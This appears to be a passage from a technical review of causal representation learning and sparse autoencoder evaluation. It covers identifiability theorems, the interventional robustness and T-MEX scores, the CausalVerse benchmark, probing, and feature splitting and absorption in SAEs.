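Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the altitude and temperature of weather stations as an example. With invented numbers, for altitude $A$ in kilometres and temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius, the model could be

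$$A := u_A, \qquad T := 15 - 6.5A + u_T$$

where $u_T$ averages zero. The do-operation represents an intervention. It replaces one assignment and leaves the others alone. Moving a station to 2 kilometres, written $\mathrm{do}(A := 2)$, gives it an average temperature of 2 degrees. Heating or cooling the station to 2 degrees, $\mathrm{do}(T := 2)$, doesn't change its altitude. *Observing* a temperature of 2 degrees is different, since it suggests that the station is high up. The two distributions $p(A \mid T = 2)$ and $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(T := 2))$ differ, and only the second describes the result of an action.

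A perfect (or hard) intervention cuts a variable off from its parents, by setting it to a constant or by drawing it from a distribution that does not depend on them. A soft intervention changes the variable's assignment but may still let its parents influence it. A change in the weather that makes $u_T$ more variable is a soft intervention, because high stations remain colder than low ones.

Schölkopf and colleagues add a principle of independent mechanisms, where a mechanism is the distribution of a variable given its parents. Changing one mechanism should not change the others, and knowing one should give no information about the others. For example, altitude $A$ is distributed differently in Austria and Switzerland, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so the distribution of temperature $T$ given altitude is too. Only the first term of the causal factorisation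 $p(A)\,p(T \mid A)$ therefore differs between the countries, whereas both terms differ in the reverse factorisation $p(T)\,p(A \mid T)$, which Schölkopf and colleagues call entangled. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in the world should affect only a few terms of the causal factorisation.

### Why independence is the wrong target

Independent mechanisms don't imply independent variables. Altitude $A$ and temperature $T$, for example, correlate strongly even though each has its own mechanism. Suppose an encoder receives photographs of stations in which both are visible, and training forces its latents to be independent. It could output $A$ and $u_T = T - 15 + 6.5A$, which are independent and together determine the picture, but it couldn't output $A$ and $T$. Neither latent is then the temperature. Raising $u_T$ alone would show a warmer station at the same altitude,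 but showing a higher station at the same temperature would require changing both latents.

Early work on disentanglement mostly assumed independent factors. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this as the special case in which the causal graph has no arrows. Factors can also be dependent without causing each other. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a fork and a knife, which tend to appear together although a good representation would keep them separate. Träuble and colleagues show that a VAE with independent latents must mix correlated factors to fit the data perfectly. This is a consequence of aiming for independence, whereas a representation should instead make it possible to intervene on each factor separately.

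### What restores identifiability

One remedy is to provide pairs of observations from before and after a change. If $z_1$ rises by 1 in the Gaussian example, the correct code changes by (1, 0) and the rotated code by (0.71, 0.71). Training that favors codes in which few latents change within each pair will therefore reject the rotated one. Träuble and colleagues got their best results from such pairs, which are easy to simulate but hard to collect because everything except the changed factor has to stay the same. Consecutive video frames can serve as a substitute if only a few factors change between them.

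Data from several environments can replace the pairs. An environment is a separate dataset in which the factors have a different distribution but produce the observations in the same way. For example, each dataset could come from laboratory cells with a different gene disabled. No cell in one dataset needs a counterpart in another. But the environments must differ in informative ways, and the most informative change is an intervention on a single factor.

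The weather station example shows why theorems often require perfect interventions. The wrong code, $(A, u_T)$, has independent latents. If a soft intervention changes only the spread of $u_T$, the latents remain independent, and the code still fits a model with two unrelated factors. If a perfect intervention sets temperatures at random, regardless of altitude, the second latent becomes $T - 15 + 6.5A$, with $T$ independent of $A$. This correlates with the first latent, so the code no longer fits that model.

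von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. It assumes that

- the learner knows the number of factors, $n$;
- the observation is a smooth, invertible function of the factors, and this function is the same in every environment;
- the causal graph has no loops, and no two causal influences happen to cancel out exactly;
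- each intervention is perfect and affects one factor, leaving the other mechanisms unchanged;
- every factor has a pair of environments with two distinct perfect interventions on it.

The data then determine the causal graph, and each factor up to relabelling and an invertible function of that factor alone. This is the elementwise nonlinear class from the section on definitions. Neither the causal assignments nor the function that produces the observations needs a particular form. For two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each factor, provided the distributions aren't finely tuned to one another.

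The pairing of environments provides information about the interventions, even though the title describes them as unknown. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) classes the result among those that rely on coupled interventions. It proves that when each intervention targets a single factor, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the factors' names.

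### Weaker interventions and fewer environments

Ng and colleagues allow interventions that are soft, have unknown targets and affect several factors at once. This suits genetics, where common techniques reduce or increase a gene's activity without cutting it off from its causes. But they assume that each factor is a smooth function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, and that the environments vary enough. Their conditions require at least eight environments even when there are only two factors and one causes the other.

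Under these assumptions, the data determine the whole graph but not every factor. A latent may mix a factor with its "surrounding parents", meaning parents that also directly cause all of the factor's children. In the weather example, temperature has no children, so altitude counts as a surrounding parent and the temperature latent may contain some altitude. A third factor that depends on temperature alone, such as how fast the snow melts, would remove this ambiguity. More generally, *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that identifiability typically holds only up to a class that depends on the available interventions.

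Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduced the number of environments needed for linear models. Single-factor interventions require a number of environments proportional to $d$, the number of factors. If each environment intervenes on several factors, roughly $\log d$ environments are enough, even when the learner doesn't know the targets. For every pair of factors, one environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. Four environments can do this for six factors if each factor is a target in a different two of them, and thirteen can do it for 1,000 factors. The design also needs data collected without interventions and noise in two differently scaled versions.

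Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also bound the estimation error for a finite sample, and they know of only one earlier work in causal representation learning that did so.

| Result | Interventions | Main restriction | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two perfect ones per factor, one factor at a time | Learner knows which environments share a target | Graph, and each factor up to an invertible function |
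| Ng and colleagues | Soft or perfect, on any number of factors | Gaussian additive noise, many varied environments | Graph, and each factor up to mixing with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Perfect, on several factors at once | Linear throughout | Graph, and each factor up to rescaling |

These theorems concern the factors, not any particular trained encoder. Each encoder still needs testing because it may fail if the data break an assumption or training goes badly.

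### The interventional robustness score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, designed a test around the do-operation. They assume that the factors don't cause one another, though a common cause may make them dependent. In their example, a robot handles objects from 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in certain colours. A latent that encodes shape should stay constant when someone repaints the object. The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how much the latent can change in the worst case.

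Write $\hat z_l$ for the latent, $z_i$ for the factor it is supposed to encode and $z_{-i}$ for all the other factors.

1. Set $z_i$ to a value $a$, let the other factors vary, and record the latent's average, $\mathbb{E}[\hat z_l \mid \mathrm{do}(z_i := a)]$.
2. Keep $z_i$ at $a$, set the others to particular values $b$, and measure how far the latent's average moves:
$$\mathrm{PIDA}(a, b) = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z_l \mid \mathrm{do}(z_i := a)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat z_l \mid \mathrm{do}(z_i := a,\ z_{-i} := b)]\,\Big|$$
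3. Take the largest such distance over all choices of $b$.
4. Average these maxima over the values $a$, weighted by how often each occurs.
5. Divide by the largest distance between the latent and its overall average when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

The abbreviation stands for post-interventional disagreement. Suter and colleagues repeat the calculation for every factor and keep the best score. The factor with that score is the one the latent mainly encodes.

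For example, let size $s$ and position $p$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine combinations equally common, and let the latent be $3s + p$. When $s$ is fixed at $a$, the latent averages $3a$ and differs from this by at most 1. When nothing is fixed, it averages 0 and differs from this by at most 4. The score for size is therefore $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The score for position is $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$, so the latent mainly encodes size and scores 0.75. By the same arithmetic, a latent that sums $K$ such factors with equal weights scores $1/K$, so an equal mixture of two factors scores 0.5 rather than 0.

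The test doesn't always require new experiments. If a dataset contains every combination of factors equally often, as many synthetic image sets do, the researcher can select images that share a factor value. If the factors are correlated, Suter and colleagues reweight the data. To find the effect of painting objects red, for example, they weight each shape by its frequency in the whole dataset rather than among red objects. Reweighting works only if the data include the necessary combinations.

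IRS is closest in purpose to DCI disentanglement, since both concern how many factors affect one latent. Neither penalises a representation for encoding a factor twice. The FactorVAE score records only which latent varies least, while IRS measures how far each one moves. IRS differs most from the other scores in taking the maximum in step 3. Suppose a latent equals a two-valued size factor, −1 or 1, at 99 of 100 orientations, and is 0 at the last one. Its mutual information with size is 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, and it carries little information about orientation. Its IRS is only 0.01, because the maximum is determined by the one orientation at which the latent doesn't encode size.

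Suter and colleagues found a less extreme case in a VAE trained on the pictures of hearts, ovals and squares. One latent followed size almost linearly on average, and ranked in the top 18 per cent by importance and the top third by mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent by IRS, because changing the object's position or orientation could shift it considerably. They recommend using IRS alongside the other scores. The worst case may be what matters for a safety-critical system, but taking a maximum also makes IRS sensitive to a single odd image.

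Like the earlier scores, IRS tests only whether a latent tracks a factor, because it intervenes on the factors and not on the latent. It also wrongly penalizes latents when one factor causes another. Moving a weather station uphill changes its temperature, so a temperature latent should respond to the change in altitude, but IRS counts that response against it.

### T-MEX: testing which factors a latent measures

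Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, address causally related factors. They treat a latent as a measuring instrument and ask whether it measures only the factors it is supposed to measure. Ordinary scores can't answer this. Suppose that $z_2 := a z_1 + e$, and that a latent depends on $z_1$ alone. The best prediction of $z_2$ from this latent has

$$R^2(z_2, \hat z) = \frac{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1)}{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; R^2(z_1, \hat z)$$

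If altitude accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in temperature, a perfect altitude latent predicts temperature with an $R^2$ of 0.8, even though it contains no information about temperature beyond what altitude provides. Yao and colleagues also argue that MCC can reach 1 for a latent that mixes two factors, though only if the factors correlate perfectly.

Their score, test-based measurement exclusivity or T-MEX, compares situations in which the other factors have the same values. If a latent measures only altitude, then among stations at the same altitude it should be unrelated to temperature. The procedure has three steps:

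1. Write down a table $V$ of expectations, with 1 where a latent should depend on a factor and 0 where it should not.
2. For every latent $\hat z_j$ and factor $z_i$, run a statistical test of whether the two are independent given all the other factors. Enter 1 in a second table, $W$, if the test rejects independence, and 0 otherwise.
3. Count the entries in which $V$ and $W$ differ.

A score of 0 is perfect, but even a perfect encoder will sometimes score higher by chance. If each test wrongly rejects independence at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and detects real dependence at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time, the expected score of a perfect encoder is at most

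$$\alpha \times (\text{zeros in } V) \;+\; (1 - \beta) \times (\text{ones in } V)$$

Yao and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with three causally related latent factors. One latent was supposed to measure only $z_1$, so $V$ had a single one and two zeros, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$ the bound is 0.1. They compared a fully trained encoder, an undertrained one, and a copy of the fully trained encoder with $z_2$ and $z_3$ deliberately mixed in. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

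| Encoder | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $z_1$ | $R^2$ for $z_2$ | $R^2$ for $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

By $R^2$ alone, the deliberately mixed encoder looks more specific to $z_1$ than the fully trained one, because it predicts the other two factors less well. T-MEX ranks the two correctly. Yao and colleagues also used each latent to correct for $z_1$ when estimating the effect of one further variable on another, and encoders with higher T-MEX scores gave more biased estimates.

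They then applied the score to 2,400 models that classify grooming in videos of ants, from an experiment on how exposure to a pathogen changes the ants' behaviour. Among models with more than 80 per cent accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 ($p = 0.0047$). A model can classify most frames correctly and still make errors that depend on the treatment, which would distort the comparison between treated and untreated ants.

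T-MEX uses only observational data, replacing intervention with conditioning. It needs a label for every factor, and Schölkopf and colleagues warn that conditional independence is notoriously difficult to test when several continuous variables must be held fixed. With too few samples the tests will miss real mixing, and with very many they will flag mixing too slight to matter, because the score counts dependences without measuring their size. The test also fails when the other factors fully determine one factor. In the electrical circuit from the section on definitions, for example, voltage cannot vary once current and resistance are fixed.

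The count would be hard to interpret for a large sparse autoencoder. Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 latents, each of which should measure exactly one of ten concepts. At $\alpha = 0.05$, even a perfect dictionary could produce about 1,800 false alarms among the 36,864 entries that should be zero. Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests, which would reduce false alarms but make real mixing harder to detect.

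### Results on simulated scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing how well methods recover causal factors from realistic images. Its 24 computer-generated scenes have known causal graphs and between 3 and 129 known factors each. The benchmark contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic.

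They scored methods with MCC, which requires one latent per factor, and with the $R^2$ of a regression that predicts a whole block of factors from a block of latents. Recovering blocks is a weaker goal, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines as finding each block of factors up to an invertible function of that block. This allows any amount of mixing within a block. The table shows averages over three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and refracted light.

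| Method | MCC | Block $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on the true factor values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change, which uses differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview, which uses several views of a scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity, which assumes few causal links | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised model shows that the network could represent the factors separately. Three of the other methods captured most of the information but didn't give each factor its own latent. This is expected for Contrastive Learning and Multiview, whose theory guarantees recovery only of blocks of factors. The theory for Sufficient Change guarantees recovery of individual factors, but it requires at least $2n + 1$ environments, where $n$ is the number of latents that vary between them, and these scenes had four. On two sets of videos,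 five methods designed for sequences reached MCCs of only 0.17 to 0.25.

Chen and colleagues also generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments to meet the assumptions, and the MCC of Sufficient Change clearly improved. When they gave the method wrong environment labels for the pictures of people, its $R^2$ fell to −6.8, far worse than always predicting the average. So the guarantees have practical value, but a user who is wrong about the assumptions gets no warning from the method. The scores also call for caution because physical laws connect the factors in these scenes. Yao and colleagues showed that in this situation $R^2$ can make a latent appear to measure a factor that it only predicts.

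### Three levels of causal claim

Researchers who study language models face the same gap between predicting and measuring. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims into the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

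| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations correlate with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a new value change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
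| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this case | The same change works on other prompts |

An accurate probe supports only the first level. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals, in which case changing the activations would not affect the refusals. Interventions can rule this out. If replacing a component's activations changes the output, the component is sufficient to change it, but another component might be too, so the first need not be *the* mechanism. Similarly, if adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model more polite, the direction can be used to control politeness, but the model may not use it when producing polite text on its own, and the direction may also affect other concepts.

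Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they say may imply a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode the information. They present the check as a pilot study and attribute the mismatches to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

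The impossibility theorem is relevant to sparse autoencoders because, if an autoencoder were trained on reconstruction alone, its latents could be remixed in any invertible way without changing the loss, as long as the decoder undid the remixing. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these remixings, but different sparse dictionaries can still reach similar losses. Sparsity is therefore a built-in preference of the kind Locatello and colleagues called for, and whether it leads to the right features depends on the data. One method with an identifiability guarantee, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. It can separate only concepts that vary separately, so if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, no feature will represent sentiment alone.

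### Objections to using the framework for trained networks

Causal representation learning assumes that real factors generated the data and that an encoder either recovers them or doesn't. A language model's activations come with no list of such factors. Joshi and colleagues therefore redefine the goal in terms of what a representation allows an investigator to do, and they treat two explanations as equivalent if no available intervention can distinguish them. This keeps the framework usable, but its conclusions depend on which interventions the investigator has. Someone with a wider range of interventions could split a concept that another researcher had reported as a single feature.

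The theorems' assumptions also fit language models poorly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume a known number of factors and an invertible map from factors to observations. Under superposition, a linear map from features to activations can't be invertible, because several combinations of features produce the same activations. If few features are active at once, sparsity may still identify the right combination, but their theorem doesn't cover that case. Perfect interventions on text are also hard to arrange. For example, rewriting a review to make it positive usually changes its vocabulary and often its length.

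Another objection is that identifiability is unnecessary. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and coauthors hold that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that identifiability specifies when it should. They cite probes on SAE features that fail when the distribution of texts changes. The reply is sound in principle, but the CausalVerse results weaken it in practice because methods with guarantees did badly when their assumptions failed. A researcher who can't check the assumptions still has to test the features on the intended task. The recovery needed also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs only recovery up to affine maps and steering only the right block of latents, while editing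 a single fact needs individual factors.

Neural networks suit causal methods better than most systems in one respect. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues regard it as an open question when such experiments amount to full counterfactuals. For a claim about the activation itself, a rerun with the same random choices seems to be enough. A claim about a concept is harder to test. To find out what the model would have written had it represented a review as positive, the researcher must already know which change to the activations makes the model represent the review as positive and changes nothing else.

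## Matching sparse features to human concepts

The simplest evidence about an SAE feature is which inputs activate it. If people have labelled the inputs for a concept, a researcher can compare the feature's activations with those labels. The feature's precision is the share of its activating inputs that have the concept. Its recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate it. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, is high only when both are high.

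Disentanglement and completeness carry over fairly directly to sparse features. A disentangled feature has high precision for one concept. If the representation of that concept is also complete, the feature has high recall too. But precision depends on which inputs the researcher includes. A feature that is active only on the past-tense sentences in a set of film reviews might also be active on computer code, which the set doesn't contain. Mueller and colleagues compute DCI and MCC for SAEs, but most tests evaluate one concept at a time.

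### Probing a few latents

The commonest of these tests is k-sparse probing, which measures how well a handful of latents predict a concept. Karvonen and colleagues run it on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or the language of a document:

1. Encode the activations for 4,000 labelled training texts, and average each latent over the tokens of each text.
2. Rank the latents by how much their mean differs between texts with the concept, $T_1$, and texts without it, $T_0$. If $Z_{ji}$ is the value of latent $i$ on text $j$, the difference is
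$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} Z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} Z_{ji}\right|$$
3. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

They repeat this with probes on $k = 1$, 2 and 5 latents. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that one latent is nearly enough to detect the concept. If accuracy is much higher at $k = 5$, the concept is spread over several latents. Suppose half the texts have the concept, one latent is active on half of those, another is active on the other half, and neither is active on anything else. The best single latent then gives 75 per cent accuracy, and the two together give 100 per cent. If accuracy is low even at $k = 5$ but a probe on the model's full activations does well, the SAE has either lost the concept or spread it over many latents.

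Applying the same procedure to single coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's activations gave an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE scored clearly higher. Differences between SAEs were small and the scores are noisy, so a narrow lead is weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

High accuracy at $k = 1$ is also weak evidence of disentanglement, because the ranking selects any latent whose activation differs between the two groups, whatever the reason. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used single latents to recognise headlines published during the Obama administration. The best one responds to strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation, yet it reached an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

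### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents make concepts easier to detect than raw activations do. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and probed Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. They compared SAE probes that used 16 or 128 latents with five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

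Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures its AUC on test data. This avoids the unfair advantage SAEs would get from trying many of them and reporting only the best. The researchers ran this selection with and without the SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC was slightly lower than without the SAE probes.

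SAEs made no meaningful difference when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. They had been expected to help more in such cases, since a dictionary of ready-made concepts should leave less to learn. SAE probes also failed to beat logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" had looked right only because the original sentences were all in English.

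In an earlier experiment by Bricken and coauthors, SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was weak. In their own tests, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both kinds of probe used only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens. This share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use all the tokens.

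These results don't prove that the latents are entangled, because an ordinary probe can combine all of a model's activations, while the SAE probe has only a few latents from an imperfect reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. But the results do remove one argument for SAEs, that a concept with its own latent should be easier to detect.

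Human labels can also be wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to differ from the labels mainly where the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On mislabelled sentences, the latent outperformed probes trained on the faulty labels. A score based on how well the latent matched the original labels would have penalised it where it was correct and the labels were not.

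### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. In Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied splitting using a concept with exact labels, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, words beginning with L had two latents, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. The paper counts a split whenever adding one more latent to a k-sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03. Clear cases like this one raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

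Splitting is a failure of completeness only. Both L latents are precise. In a table of importances like the one DCI uses, each latent's row would show importance for only one concept, but that concept's column would be divided between the two latents. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because a researcher can find the separate latents and may even prefer them. It does matter when someone tries to remove a concept and misses one of its latents.

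### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found a worse failure in a layer 3 SAE, where a latent with an F1 of 0.81 appears to detect words that start with S. It does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

The second latent carries the missing information. It has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other words, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the second latent's component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest of it had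 no significant effect. They say that the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and let every latent write a direction of length 1. The model represents "short" as $p + c$ and, ignoring everything else about them, other S-words as $p$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

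| Dictionary | Latent 1 writes | Latent 2 writes | Their values on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $p$ | $c$ | 1 and 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorbing | $p$ | $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 0 and 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The absorbing dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty on "short" and the same penalty on other S-words. Penalizing the number of active latents gives the same ranking, because the absorbing dictionary uses one latent on "short" and the other dictionary uses two. A standard encoder can implement the absorbing dictionary. Latent 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - c)\cdot x)$, which is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". This works because "short" always starts with S. If $c$ could appear without $p$, latent 2 would wrongly add some of $p$.

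Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the decoder direction of the specific feature's latent was the sum of both features' directions, and the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. The other two features were unaffected.

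To measure absorption in a language model, they

1. find the main latents for a letter with k-sparse probing, including any splits;
2. collect the words that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent;
3. estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the model's preference for the correct letter;
4. count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0;
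5. divide the count by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples. Every language-model SAE tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents absorb the concept together. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token, so ablation at the word itself has little effect.

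Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with projections onto the probe's direction, so their version works at every layer. They sum the main latents' contributions along this direction, $m$, and those of the likely absorbing latents, $a$. A word scores $a/(a+m)$ if the main latents contribute less than the activations contain along the direction and the absorbing latents make up enough of the difference. All other words score 0, and the result is the average over words. For example, if the main latent contributes 2 units and two absorbing latents contribute 5 and 1, the word's score is $6/8 = 0.75$. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

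Absorption shows how a feature can track one concept and affect another. The "short" latent looks highly specific when judged by the inputs that activate it, but ablating it also removes information about the first letter. Ablating only the main S latent to hide first letters from the model would therefore leave that information in the "short" latent.

### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

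The tests so far start from a concept and look for latents. Others start from the latents and measure how single-minded each one is.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, began by listing the 80 most active units for each concept and checking how many appeared on every list. For parts of speech, about 38 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's own neurons did, against about 18 per cent for an SAE with 16,000 latents. But this treats all shared units alike, even if a unit responds weakly to nouns and strongly to verbs. Their main score therefore compares whole distributions. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's values on inputs with concept $i$, for $k$ concepts, and let $\bar f$ be the average of these distributions. The unit's separability is

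$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. $D$ is 0 if the unit behaves identically for all concepts and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The table gives averages over all units.

| Concepts | Model's neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
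| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The SAEs score higher throughout, but some of the gain may come from how the score is calculated. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 if all its activity falls on one concept, so a latent that is active on a single sentence automatically scores 1. Large dictionaries contain many rarely active latents. Latents that respond to several concepts at different strengths can also score highly. For example, a latent whose activation is always near 1 for sports and near 5 for business has a separability of 1 on those two topics.

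Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, take the opposite view of such latents. They record only whether a latent is active, so that a latent scores badly if it encodes several concepts through different activation strengths. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and objects in everyday scenes.

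For each concept, the procedure finds the single latent with the best F1, then tries a group of up to three. The group starts with the latent that best matches the concept, with precision weighted above recall. The procedure then sets aside the images that latent covers, adds the latent that best matches the remaining ones, and stops when F1 no longer improves. Groups consistently matched concepts better than single latents did. Because a group counts as active if any member is active, the procedure suits a concept that has split into cases, like capital and lower-case L. It can't represent a concept that requires several latents to be active together, such as a striped belly when one latent detects stripes and another detects bellies.

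A match between a latent and a concept may still come from a confound, so Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph at a time, for example turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one. The latents for "spotted" should then switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score adds the rates at which these two changes happen, so its maximum is 2 for the bird photographs. For everyday scenes they only removed objects, so the maximum is 1. The score was close to 0 for an untrained SAE and for random activations, whereas one established measure of whether a latent has a single meaning barely distinguished them from trained SAEs.

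Larger dictionaries often improved matching but weakened the response to edits. In TopK SAEs for the birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the response declined in most types of SAE once the dictionary passed about 1,000 latents, even though matching kept improving or levelled off. One possible reason is that larger dictionaries have latents for particular species. A latent for a spotted species would match "spotted" well across ordinary photographs, but painting spots on another bird wouldn't activate it. Klotz and colleagues describe the edits as a causal test, but the edits change the images and not the latents, as in the interventional robustness score, so they show only what a latent responds to.

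Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a standard for the whole dictionary, which they call an atomic interpretable unit basis. Each feature should represent one concept, each concept should have one feature, and the dictionary should cover every concept. No feature should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any input. (They use "completeness" for covering every concept. What this report calls completeness is closer to their "non-redundancy".)

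They object to averaging over all features equally, because a few features supply much of the activity. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8 per cent of the total activity on an input. They therefore rank features by their average share of activity and test each quarter of the ranking separately. A language model writes a description of each feature from examples that activate it strongly. Another then reads the description and tries to order three new inputs by how strongly they activate the feature, one with low, one with medium and one with high activity. The score is the proportion of perfect orderings, and random guessing would score 17 per cent.

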